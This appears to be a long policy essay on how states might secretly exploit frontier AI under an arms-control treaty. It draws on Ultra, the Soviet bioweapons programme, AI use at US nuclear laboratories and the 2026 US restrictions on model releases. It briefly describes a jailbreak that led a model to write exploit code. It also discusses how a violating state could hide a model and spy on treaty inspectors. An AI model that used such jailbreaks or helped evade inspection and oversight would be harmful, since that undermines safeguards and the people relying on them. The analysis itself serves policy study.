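A cryptographer might call a curve broken if it had only 80 bits of security left, but the state couldn't read anything protected by it with either cluster. At 64 bits, the small cluster could recover about 17 keys a year. Websites and messaging services usually create a new key for each conversation, so the state might have to choose just 17 conversations to read each year, unless the method let it use the same work to recover many keys. At 50 bits, it could read the traffic of a whole ministry.

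A signing key is a more efficient target because its owner uses it for years. A state that recovered a software company's key could sign as many false updates as it liked. But each false update would leave evidence on somebody's computer, whereas reading encrypted messages would not.

A discovery about elliptic curves would also have been worth less by late 2026 than a few years earlier. Many browsers and messaging services had already adopted ML-KEM, and connections that used it would have stayed unreadable. The state could have read mainly older recordings and traffic from neglected systems and equipment that is hard to change. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that some encryption is built into hardware for as long as the hardware lasts.

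Secrecy would have given the state more time. In June, President Trump signed an order that gave American agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange on their most valuable systems and until 2035 to finish the whole change, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. If nobody had raised the alarm, a state that made its discovery in late 2026 might have kept reading some valuable traffic for about four years and some other traffic for about nine.

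The warnings immediately shortened that schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027, eight large technology companies backed the government's call, and NIST is preparing earlier deadlines for retiring the old systems. Nobody had published the method or named an algorithm, so a credible statement that the weakness exists was enough to start destroying its value. The weakness remains useful against messages already recorded, because new encryption cannot protect a diplomatic cable that a rival copied in 2024.

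A lone discoverer would also have had to worry that someone else would find the same flaw. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months and warned that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. If both found the same flaw, a monopoly on it would probably have lasted only months. A training limit that everyone else obeyed would have helped the violator, because fewer strong models would have been searching.

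Companies have some reason not to look for ways to break encryption. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, and warned that such a discovery could "melt the internet". The news site The Information reported the instruction on 30 November, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes it. A state that wanted to read its rivals' messages would tell its researchers to work on those problems.

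### How the Allies protected Ultra

The best-documented case of such a secret is Ultra, the intelligence that the Allies got from enemy ciphers in the Second World War, especially those of the German Enigma machine. Enigma scrambled each letter through a set of rotating wheels and a board of plugged cables. The standard army version had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, or 67 bits, and operators changed the setting daily. German experts trusted that number of settings to keep their messages secure. But the machine could never turn a letter into itself, and operators often sent predictable phrases. Building on work by Polish mathematicians, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England used these weaknesses to deal with the cables separately, which left about a million wheel settings for their machines to search.

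The British knew that the Germans could shut them out by changing the machine or its procedures, so they tried to keep every use of the decrypts from pointing back to Enigma:

- **Cover stories.** British intelligence at first attributed the material to an invented spy called Boniface. Before attacking a convoy in the Mediterranean, the British would usually send an aircraft to "find" it, so that its crew could report having been spotted.
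- **Restricted distribution.** Special units carried decrypts to a short list of commanders, who had to hand them back or see them destroyed. People on the list were not supposed to go anywhere the enemy might capture them.
- **Attacks forgone.** In June 1941, the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt the ships that supplied German raiders in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, off the list so that the losses would look less suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance, and Germany lost them anyway.

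The losses alarmed the German navy, which investigated its ciphers more than once during the war but each time blamed something else, such as spies, radar or direction-finding. The Allies sometimes disagreed about how much risk to take. In 1943, American carrier groups used decrypts to attack the submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea, although the Admiralty worried that so many well-aimed attacks would reveal that the Allies were reading German messages.

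The most famous story of a sacrifice made to keep Ultra secret is probably false. Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer whose 1974 book made Ultra widely known, wrote that Winston Churchill let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry in 1940 to protect the source. Most historians reject his account because the decrypts did not clearly identify Coventry as the target in time.

About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations by early 1945, and the public learned almost nothing about it for nearly three decades. This suggests that a large programme can be kept secret, but wartime loyalty helped, and the secret still leaked to an ally when John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed decrypts to the Soviet Union. Copies of a hidden model could do much of the sorting and translating that occupied Bletchley's staff.

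A secret codebreaking method can stop working even if the other side never discovers it. In February 1942, the U-boats in the Atlantic began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read most of their messages for about ten months. The Germans made the change as a precaution and had not learned that anyone was reading their messages.

### How much Ultra changed the war

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, gave the best-known estimate. He thought the war would have lasted at least two years longer without Ultra, and perhaps four, mainly because the Allies would have had to postpone the invasion of France. The German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer estimated that steering convoys away from U-boats saved about 300 ships in the second half of 1941.

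Other historians credit Ultra with less. Clay Blair, who wrote a two-volume history of the U-boat war, argued that the submarines never came close to cutting Britain off, which would mean codebreaking prevented a smaller disaster. John Keegan, in *Intelligence in War*, argued that knowledge rarely brings victory without the force to act on it. In May 1941, for example, decrypts gave the British commander on Crete a detailed warning of the German airborne invasion, but he still lost the island.

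Hinsley's figure also depends on how the Allies would have adapted without Ultra. They might have built more escorts, or used the atomic bomb on Germany in 1945, though Hinsley left open what effect the bomb would have had. Rohwer's estimate is more reliable because it covers only one theatre over six months. Ultra was a very large advantage, but the Allies also had the ships, aircraft and factories to exploit it, and a weaker state reading the same messages would have gained less.

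German codebreakers had a similar advantage for a time. They read much of the Allied convoy cipher until June 1943, when the British replaced it after learning from their own decrypts that the Germans were reading it.

### Why a secret cannot deter

As Green and Long observed, a concealed capability cannot deter. It cannot coerce either, because coercion requires a threat, and a state can't threaten to use a capability it is hiding. Codebreaking is an unusually clear case for concealment under Green and Long's test, because a weakness that nobody else knows about is unique, and a rival that learned its messages were being read could soon stop it by changing its encryption.

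A secret can still help a state in negotiations. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and learned that Japan would accept six tons of capital ships for every ten American tons, although it was asking for seven. Because the Americans knew how far they could push, they held out for six and got it, without threatening Japan with their codebreaking. Herbert Yardley, who had led the codebreakers, published the story in 1931, and Japan improved its codes.

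A hidden model is harder to classify than a single broken cipher, because its holder can keep finding new weaknesses. The holder could reveal one discovery as a warning and keep others in reserve. The United States has done something like this, probably without meaning it as a threat. Foreign governments now know that American companies can find flaws in widely used encryption, but not which flaws or how. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government's difficulty as warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. The price of Bitcoin, whose owners prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply that week.

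Even a partial disclosure would expose a violating state, because to be believed it would have to demonstrate an ability that no permitted model could explain. Its rivals would then know it had broken the agreement, and could respond by changing their encryption, demanding inspections or restarting their own training. The threat might still be worth making in a desperate crisis. In peacetime, the state would do better to stay quiet and invent a cover story like Boniface, for example by crediting what it knows to a well-placed spy.

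Releasing the model would hurt the state's codebreakers, since any customer might find the same weakness and publish it. They would therefore lose nothing under a ban on release. The state could also use the weakness to protect the model. If the treaty's inspectors relied on the weak encryption, the state could learn from their messages which sites they suspected and when they planned to visit.

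## Secret weapons: the Soviet biological programme and AI in weapons design

A state can use a codebreaking method as soon as it works, but before it can use a new weapon it has to test it, build it in quantity and train soldiers to use it. Any of these steps can reveal the secret. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, the best-documented large violation of an arms treaty, stayed largely hidden for almost two decades, but the state gained little from it.

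### How the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet programme began in 1928. In November 1969 the United States announced it was giving up its own biological weapons, and Britain, which had already done so, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Moscow opposed the treaty until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the two superpowers then removed the ban on research and the provision for on-site inspections from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. States signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

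Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the programme, says that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to NDU Press (2016), the US National Defense University's publisher, the leaders wanted to exploit the new science of genetic engineering. The state hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines, while the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest. Together they had 40 to 50 sites, a test range on an island in the Aral Sea and tens of thousands of employees. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to start mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

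An accident nearly exposed the programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect the plant, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The cause remained disputed until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin blamed the military. Two years later, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

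Western governments learned the truth from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. By then the expansion had been under way for nearly 18 years, and the treaty had been in force for more than 14. The programme's full extent came to light only in the 1990s, according to the University of Kent's *Biopreparat*.

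The two governments confronted Moscow in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991 they pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. But his own officers habitually lied to him, so he may not have known its full extent.

In 1992 Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it. Whether he succeeded is unclear. Leitenberg says that the officers who had run it kept their posts, and that after more defections the United States and Britain concluded it was still going in September of that year. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*,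 a review by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Russia later went back to denying there had ever been an offensive programme.

### What two decades of secrecy gained

Militarily, the Soviet Union gained an option that it never used and that was probably weak. According to Leitenberg, its biological weapons could not reach the United States beyond Alaska, so the targets would have been Europe, NATO forces there and China. Soviet nuclear weapons could already destroy all of these, and a biological attack on NATO would have risked nuclear retaliation. In 1990, after nearly two decades of work on genetic engineering, the stockpile also still consisted entirely of older types.

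Secrecy further reduced the weapons' value, since they could not deter NATO if it did not know about them. Leitenberg and his co-author, Raymond Zilinskas, interviewed former officials and scientists and read internal documents, but could not determine why the state wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

Politically, the cheating worked better, at least for a while. For about 15 years the Soviet Union had the standing of a treaty member without following the restrictions. But it did not trick the Americans into disarming, because they had decided to disarm before the treaty existed. At most, the treaty made it harder for them to reverse that decision. The punishment was also mild, and American and European aid programmes helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work. The lasting damage was distrust, and American compliance reports still contained doubts about Russia's conduct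 more than twenty years later.

Soviet spies never found a secret American programme, because there wasn't one. American agencies had encouraged the search by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow that American work on biological weapons was continuing in secret. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. But a government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to do the same, and a failed search will not reassure it. Under an AI treaty, any data centre that foreigners could not enter might arouse the same suspicion.

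We know about this programme because it failed to stay secret, so it does not show that secret weapons never benefit the state that builds them. The Soviet state gained little from these weapons, but they could have killed a great many people in a war. A hidden AI model could have replaced some of Biopreparat's scientists, which would have left fewer potential defectors. The state would still have needed the plants and the test range, and the leak at Sverdlovsk might still have happened.

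### The steps from idea to fielded weapon

A missile or sensor based on a physical effect that nobody has exploited before starts as an idea. Engineers turn the idea into a design, use a computer to simulate how it would behave, and test prototypes. Factories then produce the weapon in quantity. *Fielding* means delivering it to military units along with storage, spare parts and repair crews. The people who would use it also have to train.

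This table uses invented times for a programme that takes 15 years without AI. The third column assumes that a hidden model makes the first three steps ten times faster and, with robots and 3D printing, halves the time for testing and production.

| Step | Years without AI | Years with a hidden model | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | 0.1 | Almost nothing |
| Design | 2 | 0.2 | Almost nothing |
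| Simulation | 1 | 0.1 | Power and cooling for a large computer |
| Testing | 3 | 1.5 | Launches, explosions, radio signals, activity at test ranges |
| Production | 4 | 2 | Factories, suppliers, purchases of unusual materials |
| Fielding | 2 | 2 | New storage sites, vehicles and bases |
| Training | 2 | 2 | Exercises, and many more people who know |
| **Total** | **15** | **7.9** | |

If the model speeds up only the first three steps, the programme still takes 11.4 years because it faces the same bottleneck that limits research at AI companies. Halving the time for testing and production saves almost as much again. In either case, nearly all the remaining time goes into work that outsiders might notice. A rival would have less warning, but the finished arsenal would not come as a complete surprise.

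In real programmes, a failed test sends engineers back to the design. A model that can redesign a part overnight shortens each round of redesign and testing, so AI may help with testing more than the table suggests. A state can hide some of the later steps by building only a few weapons, disguising a test as civilian work or training crews in simulators, but it would then have fewer weapons or know less about whether they work.

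Software is the major exception, because it needs no factory or test range. It includes cyberweapons, codebreaking methods and new programs for equipment the state already owns, such as one that is better at detecting submarines in recordings from existing sensors. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question whether AI will enable major discoveries "in a datacenter with minimal observability". A violating state would presumably look for software weapons first.

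### Frontier models at the American nuclear laboratories

Three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear warheads for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Their use of frontier models is the best public example of a state applying such models to weapons work.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of the company's strongest models, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. By late August the model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three laboratories share. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed studying ageing plutonium and protecting against biological threats as examples of its work. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership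 with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised that company researchers with security clearances would selectively review uses in nuclear security.

Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Under the middle assumptions used for the hidden 1,000-chip cluster, it could run about 12,800 agents. Treaty inspectors might well miss a machine of that size. Detailed simulations of nuclear weapons need far more computing power. El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer that the laboratories use for these simulations, draws about 30 megawatts, enough to make a building conspicuous.

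The Los Alamos staff took to the model quickly. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes scientists who rely on AI for their most ambitious research and say it approaches problems in unexpected ways. They were also fairly relaxed about it. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". These accounts show that people find the tools useful, but not how much sooner a weapon would be ready with them.

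The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, gives a better idea of where the government expects AI to help. It connects AI systems and supercomputers across the national laboratories. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of its first 26 projects concern nuclear weapons and national security. Three of the seven are about detecting attacks, tracing radioactive material and spotting smuggling. Two would search decades of test data and help run experiments. The last two would speed up safety planning at hazardous plants and the handover from warhead designers to manufacturers. None of the seven is mainly a search for a new kind of weapon, and at least two address delays that come after design.

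The programme's first product was Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration a warhead would meet on the way to its target. AI tools helped shape the structure, place the sensors and make the vehicle more resistant to heat. A 3D printer made the 11-foot body in less than six days. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* says that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, work that normally takes about two years.

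That makes the project about five times as fast. NNSA (2026) says seven times as fast and 15 times cheaper, but it compares the project with "traditional manufacturing", which may cover only part of the work. Neither organisation separates the effect of AI from that of the printer. The flight tests were also undemanding. The team dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet, and even without air resistance an object falling that far would reach only about 440 metres a second. A warhead from a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres a second, with about 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram.

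Aires Tide was a demonstration, not meant for production. A test called Atrax was closer to a real weapon, the W93, a warhead planned for American submarines. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, Atrax went from funding to flight in about 18 months, which was quick partly because the test vehicle did not have to resemble the one the military will field. The first scheduled flight test of the W93 itself was still about two years away.

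Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, wants to go much further. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, he says that a commercial frontier model helped to design Aires Tide while running on classified machines with no outside connection. He hopes the same approach will let the United States quickly produce nuclear weapons tailored to new threats. He also thinks rivals who see this ability will have less reason to develop novel weapons of their own. His plan depends on publicity, and the government displayed Aires Tide on the National Mall in Washington. A violating state could use the same method, but it could not publicize the results without exposing its violation.

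NNSA (2026) has announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. Like the NSA with Mythos Preview, the laboratories received a model that its maker had already trained, whereas a violating state might have to train its own.

### Undersea sensing and missile submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are hard to find, so they could retaliate even if a surprise attack destroyed every missile silo and airfield at home. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to serve until late in this century. Before the last one went on its first patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time it retired.

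The arithmetic is simple. If progress speeds up by a factor *s* in 2030, then in year *t* the field reaches the level once expected for the year

2030 + *s*(*t* − 2030).

With *s* at 10, the field in 2040 reaches the level once expected for 2130. The gap of fifty years implies that the last boat retires in about 2080. The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Speed-up from 2030 | Level reached in 2040 | When the field reaches the level expected for 2080 |
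|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 2048 | 2057 |
| 3 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10 | 2130 | 2035 |

The first row uses the 1.82-fold speed-up from the earlier research example. Here, trials at sea are the half of the work that AI cannot accelerate. At that pace, the submarines would still face much better sensors than their designers planned for, but their navy would have decades to respond instead of five years.

Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold pace as an illustration, not a forecast. Microsoft's chief executive hopes for the same pace, with 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials made in 25. Pruet and colleagues also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's opposite worry that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. They concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.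 Even for AI research, which does not require ships, METR's estimate for Anthropic was only a doubling.

A century of research also doesn't guarantee a proportionate improvement in detection, because physical limits may prevent it. Pruet and colleagues discuss one method that looks for the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. At a distance, that disturbance weakens with the cube of the range, so a sensor must be a thousand times as sensitive to work from ten times as far away. It must also distinguish the submarine from the magnetic noise of the sea and the rocks below. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors practical outside the laboratory. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a discovery.

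The size of the ocean is another obstacle. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in ten million square kilometres, about a tenth of the Atlantic. A sensor with a range of one kilometre covers about three square kilometres, so the searcher would need more than three million of them. With a range of ten kilometres, it would need about 32,000. The thousandfold gain in sensitivity therefore cuts the number of sensors about a hundredfold, but a state would still have to build, place and power tens of thousands of them and collect their signals. Other navies would probably notice. The state would need far fewer sensors if it could narrow the search, for example by following a submarine from its home port.

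An attacker also has to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If eight are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all is 43%. At 99% for each, the chance is 92%. A single surviving Columbia-class submarine would carry up to 16 missiles, each with several warheads.

The example also leaves out the other side's response. A navy that knew about a new sensor could change patrol routes, use decoys, reduce its submarines' magnetic signature or rely more on other weapons, and AI could help with all of that. If the sensor were secret, the navy would not know it had to respond. Concealment could be most dangerous in this case, especially if the breakthrough were software for sensors already in the water. The state could test it on recordings of its own submarines and might never have to deploy any new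 equipment.

### The dispute over weapons that defeat deterrence

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, argues that AI could lead to breakthroughs, for example in undersea sensing, that prevent the United States from responding to an attack. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up science while these schedules stay the same, an adversary could find new ways around American defences faster than the United States could repair them.

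Their best argument is that AI could produce ideas far more cheaply than people can. They imagine half a dozen experts who spend about a million dollars a year to produce one promising approach to a hard problem. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms for a few hundred dollars. If the total is $300, each candidate costs 30 cents, so the AI would spend less per working idea even if its ideas were three million times less likely to work.

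This applies only where checking an idea is cheap, as Generous and colleagues say. If every idea also needs a $100,000 trial at sea, each of the experts' ideas costs $1.1 million and each of the AI's just over $100,000. The experts are then better value if the AI's ideas are more than about 11 times less likely to work. Simulations could rule out most of the bad ideas before anyone paid for a trial, but only if they were accurate about an effect that nobody had used before.

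They gave codebreaking as an example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption, so that part of their warning has held up well. They had less evidence about physical weapons and knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they added that a country that had made one would hide it. Their own employer has a stake in the argument, because they also recommended a large new AI facility for the nuclear laboratories. Pruet also led the OpenAI paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the same fear.

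Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even artificial general intelligence would produce a decisive weapon. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the university's Perry World House, separates better decisions from faster ones. Better decisions help less than one might expect because a capable enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant, but it could have ended in disaster if the Allies had recognised it sooner. AI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

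Geography limits the value of intelligence too. Defenders can spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, so even the best route through their positions brings heavy losses. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and even netting, and both constantly lose equipment. An army run by a superhuman AI would lose equipment too, and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced it. Above all, Weisiger thinks no rational leader would attempt a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one that gets through could do intolerable damage.

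But Weisiger can't settle the dispute by assuming that nuclear weapons will stay easier to hide than to find, because Generous and colleagues question exactly that. He also seems too confident in *air gaps*, the practice of keeping critical computers off outside networks. The Stuxnet worm reached the isolated computers of an Iranian nuclear plant more than fifteen years ago. And Ukraine is a poor guide to secret weapons, because drones improved in public over years of fighting, whereas a hidden weapon might succeed before anyone thought of a countermeasure.

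However, the owner of a weapon kept hidden until the day of use could not rehearse on the real target, and the crews might have trained only on simulators. Generous and colleagues also suggest preserving deterrence by keeping many different means of retaliation ready, so that one breakthrough cannot stop them all. They mention options that the United States has developed but never deployed, and admit that using them could start an arms race.

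So far, the evidence favours Weisiger on weapons that a factory has to build, and Generous and colleagues on those that are mostly software. The case for a deterrence-defeating weapon would be stronger if AI discovered a superconductor or sensor that other laboratories then reproduced, or if researchers measured a speed-up in a physical science across the whole path to a working device. If a nuclear power abruptly moved its submarines closer to home or shifted warheads to other launchers, that might mean it had learned something the public had not.

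Weisiger's view would gain support if AI-designed weapons piled up waiting for tests, or if countermeasures arrived as quickly as the weapons. The W93 will be a useful check. If it reaches the fleet on roughly its old schedule despite the laboratories' computing power, then a lack of ideas or designs was not holding it up. A continued lack of announced breakthroughs would be weaker evidence, since a state that had learned to track submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.

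## The release rules of 2026: who lost access and who kept it

The NSA and the nuclear laboratories got frontier models through agreements with their developers. In June 2026 the US government also began to decide which outsiders could use such models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, then asked OpenAI to launch a new model in stages. These measures were domestic and lasted a few weeks, during which other capable models stayed on sale. They are still the closest thing to a real trial of a release ban, because outsiders lost access while the developers kept their models.

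### From a voluntary review to a ban in ten days

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities passed a threshold. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days and then help officials choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model next. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order rules out any reading that would make licences compulsory.

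The review gives the government a head start on everyone except the developer. The NSA could spend up to 30 days using a new model to search foreign networks for weaknesses before any bank or hospital could use it to check its own systems. The order requires limits on how the government uses the model but leaves the details to the agencies.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

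Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. It ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

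The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several flaws and, for one of them, also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

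Lutnick based the directive on export-control law, not on the new order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this was new. The department treated letting a foreigner use a model over the internet as an export, although in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's drafters thought the department had no such power. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued. A congressional letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also questioned the new use of these powers.

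### How the two models came back

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

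The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners, including those abroad. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power. The review was formally voluntary, but after June any developer considering declining it knew that the government could also impose controls.

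The suspension also affected the government's own hackers. The Economist's defence editor cited a US official who said the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Defense One reported that the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions of the model under prior arrangements.

Nothing in the directive, as Anthropic described it, stopped the company's American staff from using either model.

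### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while the Anthropic dispute was still going on, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

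The preview began on 26 June with about 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The administration cleared the model on 7 July, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

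Some people had already had access to the model for longer than those 13 days. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reports that many of the most enthusiastic early reviews came from OpenAI employees, and that the head of another company said he had been testing it "for months".

To estimate what such a delay is worth to a developer, suppose the new model makes research 10% faster than the best model competitors can buy. The developer gains 1.3 days of extra progress in 13 days and three days in a 30-day review. If the model makes research 50% faster, the gains are 6.5 and 15 days. A delay of a few weeks therefore gives the developer a small lead unless the new model is far better than anything on sale. Under a permanent ban on release, the lead would grow by 36 days a year in the first case and about six months a year in the second, until competitors built an equally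 good model.

| Measure | Who lost access or had to wait | Who kept it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 | All customers and Anthropic's foreign staff | Anthropic's American staff | 19 days for customers |
| Directive on Mythos 5 | All partners, parts of the NSA and Anthropic's foreign staff | Anthropic's American staff | 14 days for more than 100 US institutions, at least 18 for partners abroad |
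| Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | The public and most companies | OpenAI's staff and about 20 approved companies | 13 days |
| August review framework | Outside users and perhaps the developer's own staff | Government reviewers | Up to 30 days for each model |

### The August framework and employees' own access

On 4 August officials presented the review framework to a few companies at the White House. They did not publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still secret. Outsiders know about it only from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

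According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

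Axios does not specify whose employees it means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thinks the phrase seems to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this is the only American measure of 2026 aimed at internal use itself, since the June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees only because they were foreign. The phrase could also mean government employees who handle the models during the review, in which case developers would keep using their models as before.

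Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would do little about a model that its developer uses only internally. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a company could use one internally for months before the review began. The order counts the 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a company that never plans a release has no date to count from. Participation is also voluntary.

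Excluding open models leaves another gap. Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But an American review could hardly stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Some critics also object to who runs the review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill that would have a civilian-led body run it, says AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". An agency that both picks the models for review and wants to use them has a reason to pick the most useful ones and keep them for the full 30 days.

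### Whether the ban hurt defenders more than attackers

Two days after the directive, more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. The signatories came from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. By 16 June, nearly 150 people had signed.

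They argue that programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws in new and old software before adversaries can exploit them. Because the best Chinese open models are only months behind, they say, withdrawing the best American models slows defenders but does little to hinder attackers, who can use other models. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. Stamos also worried about the precedent. He said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had signalled that American models "can't do defensive security research".

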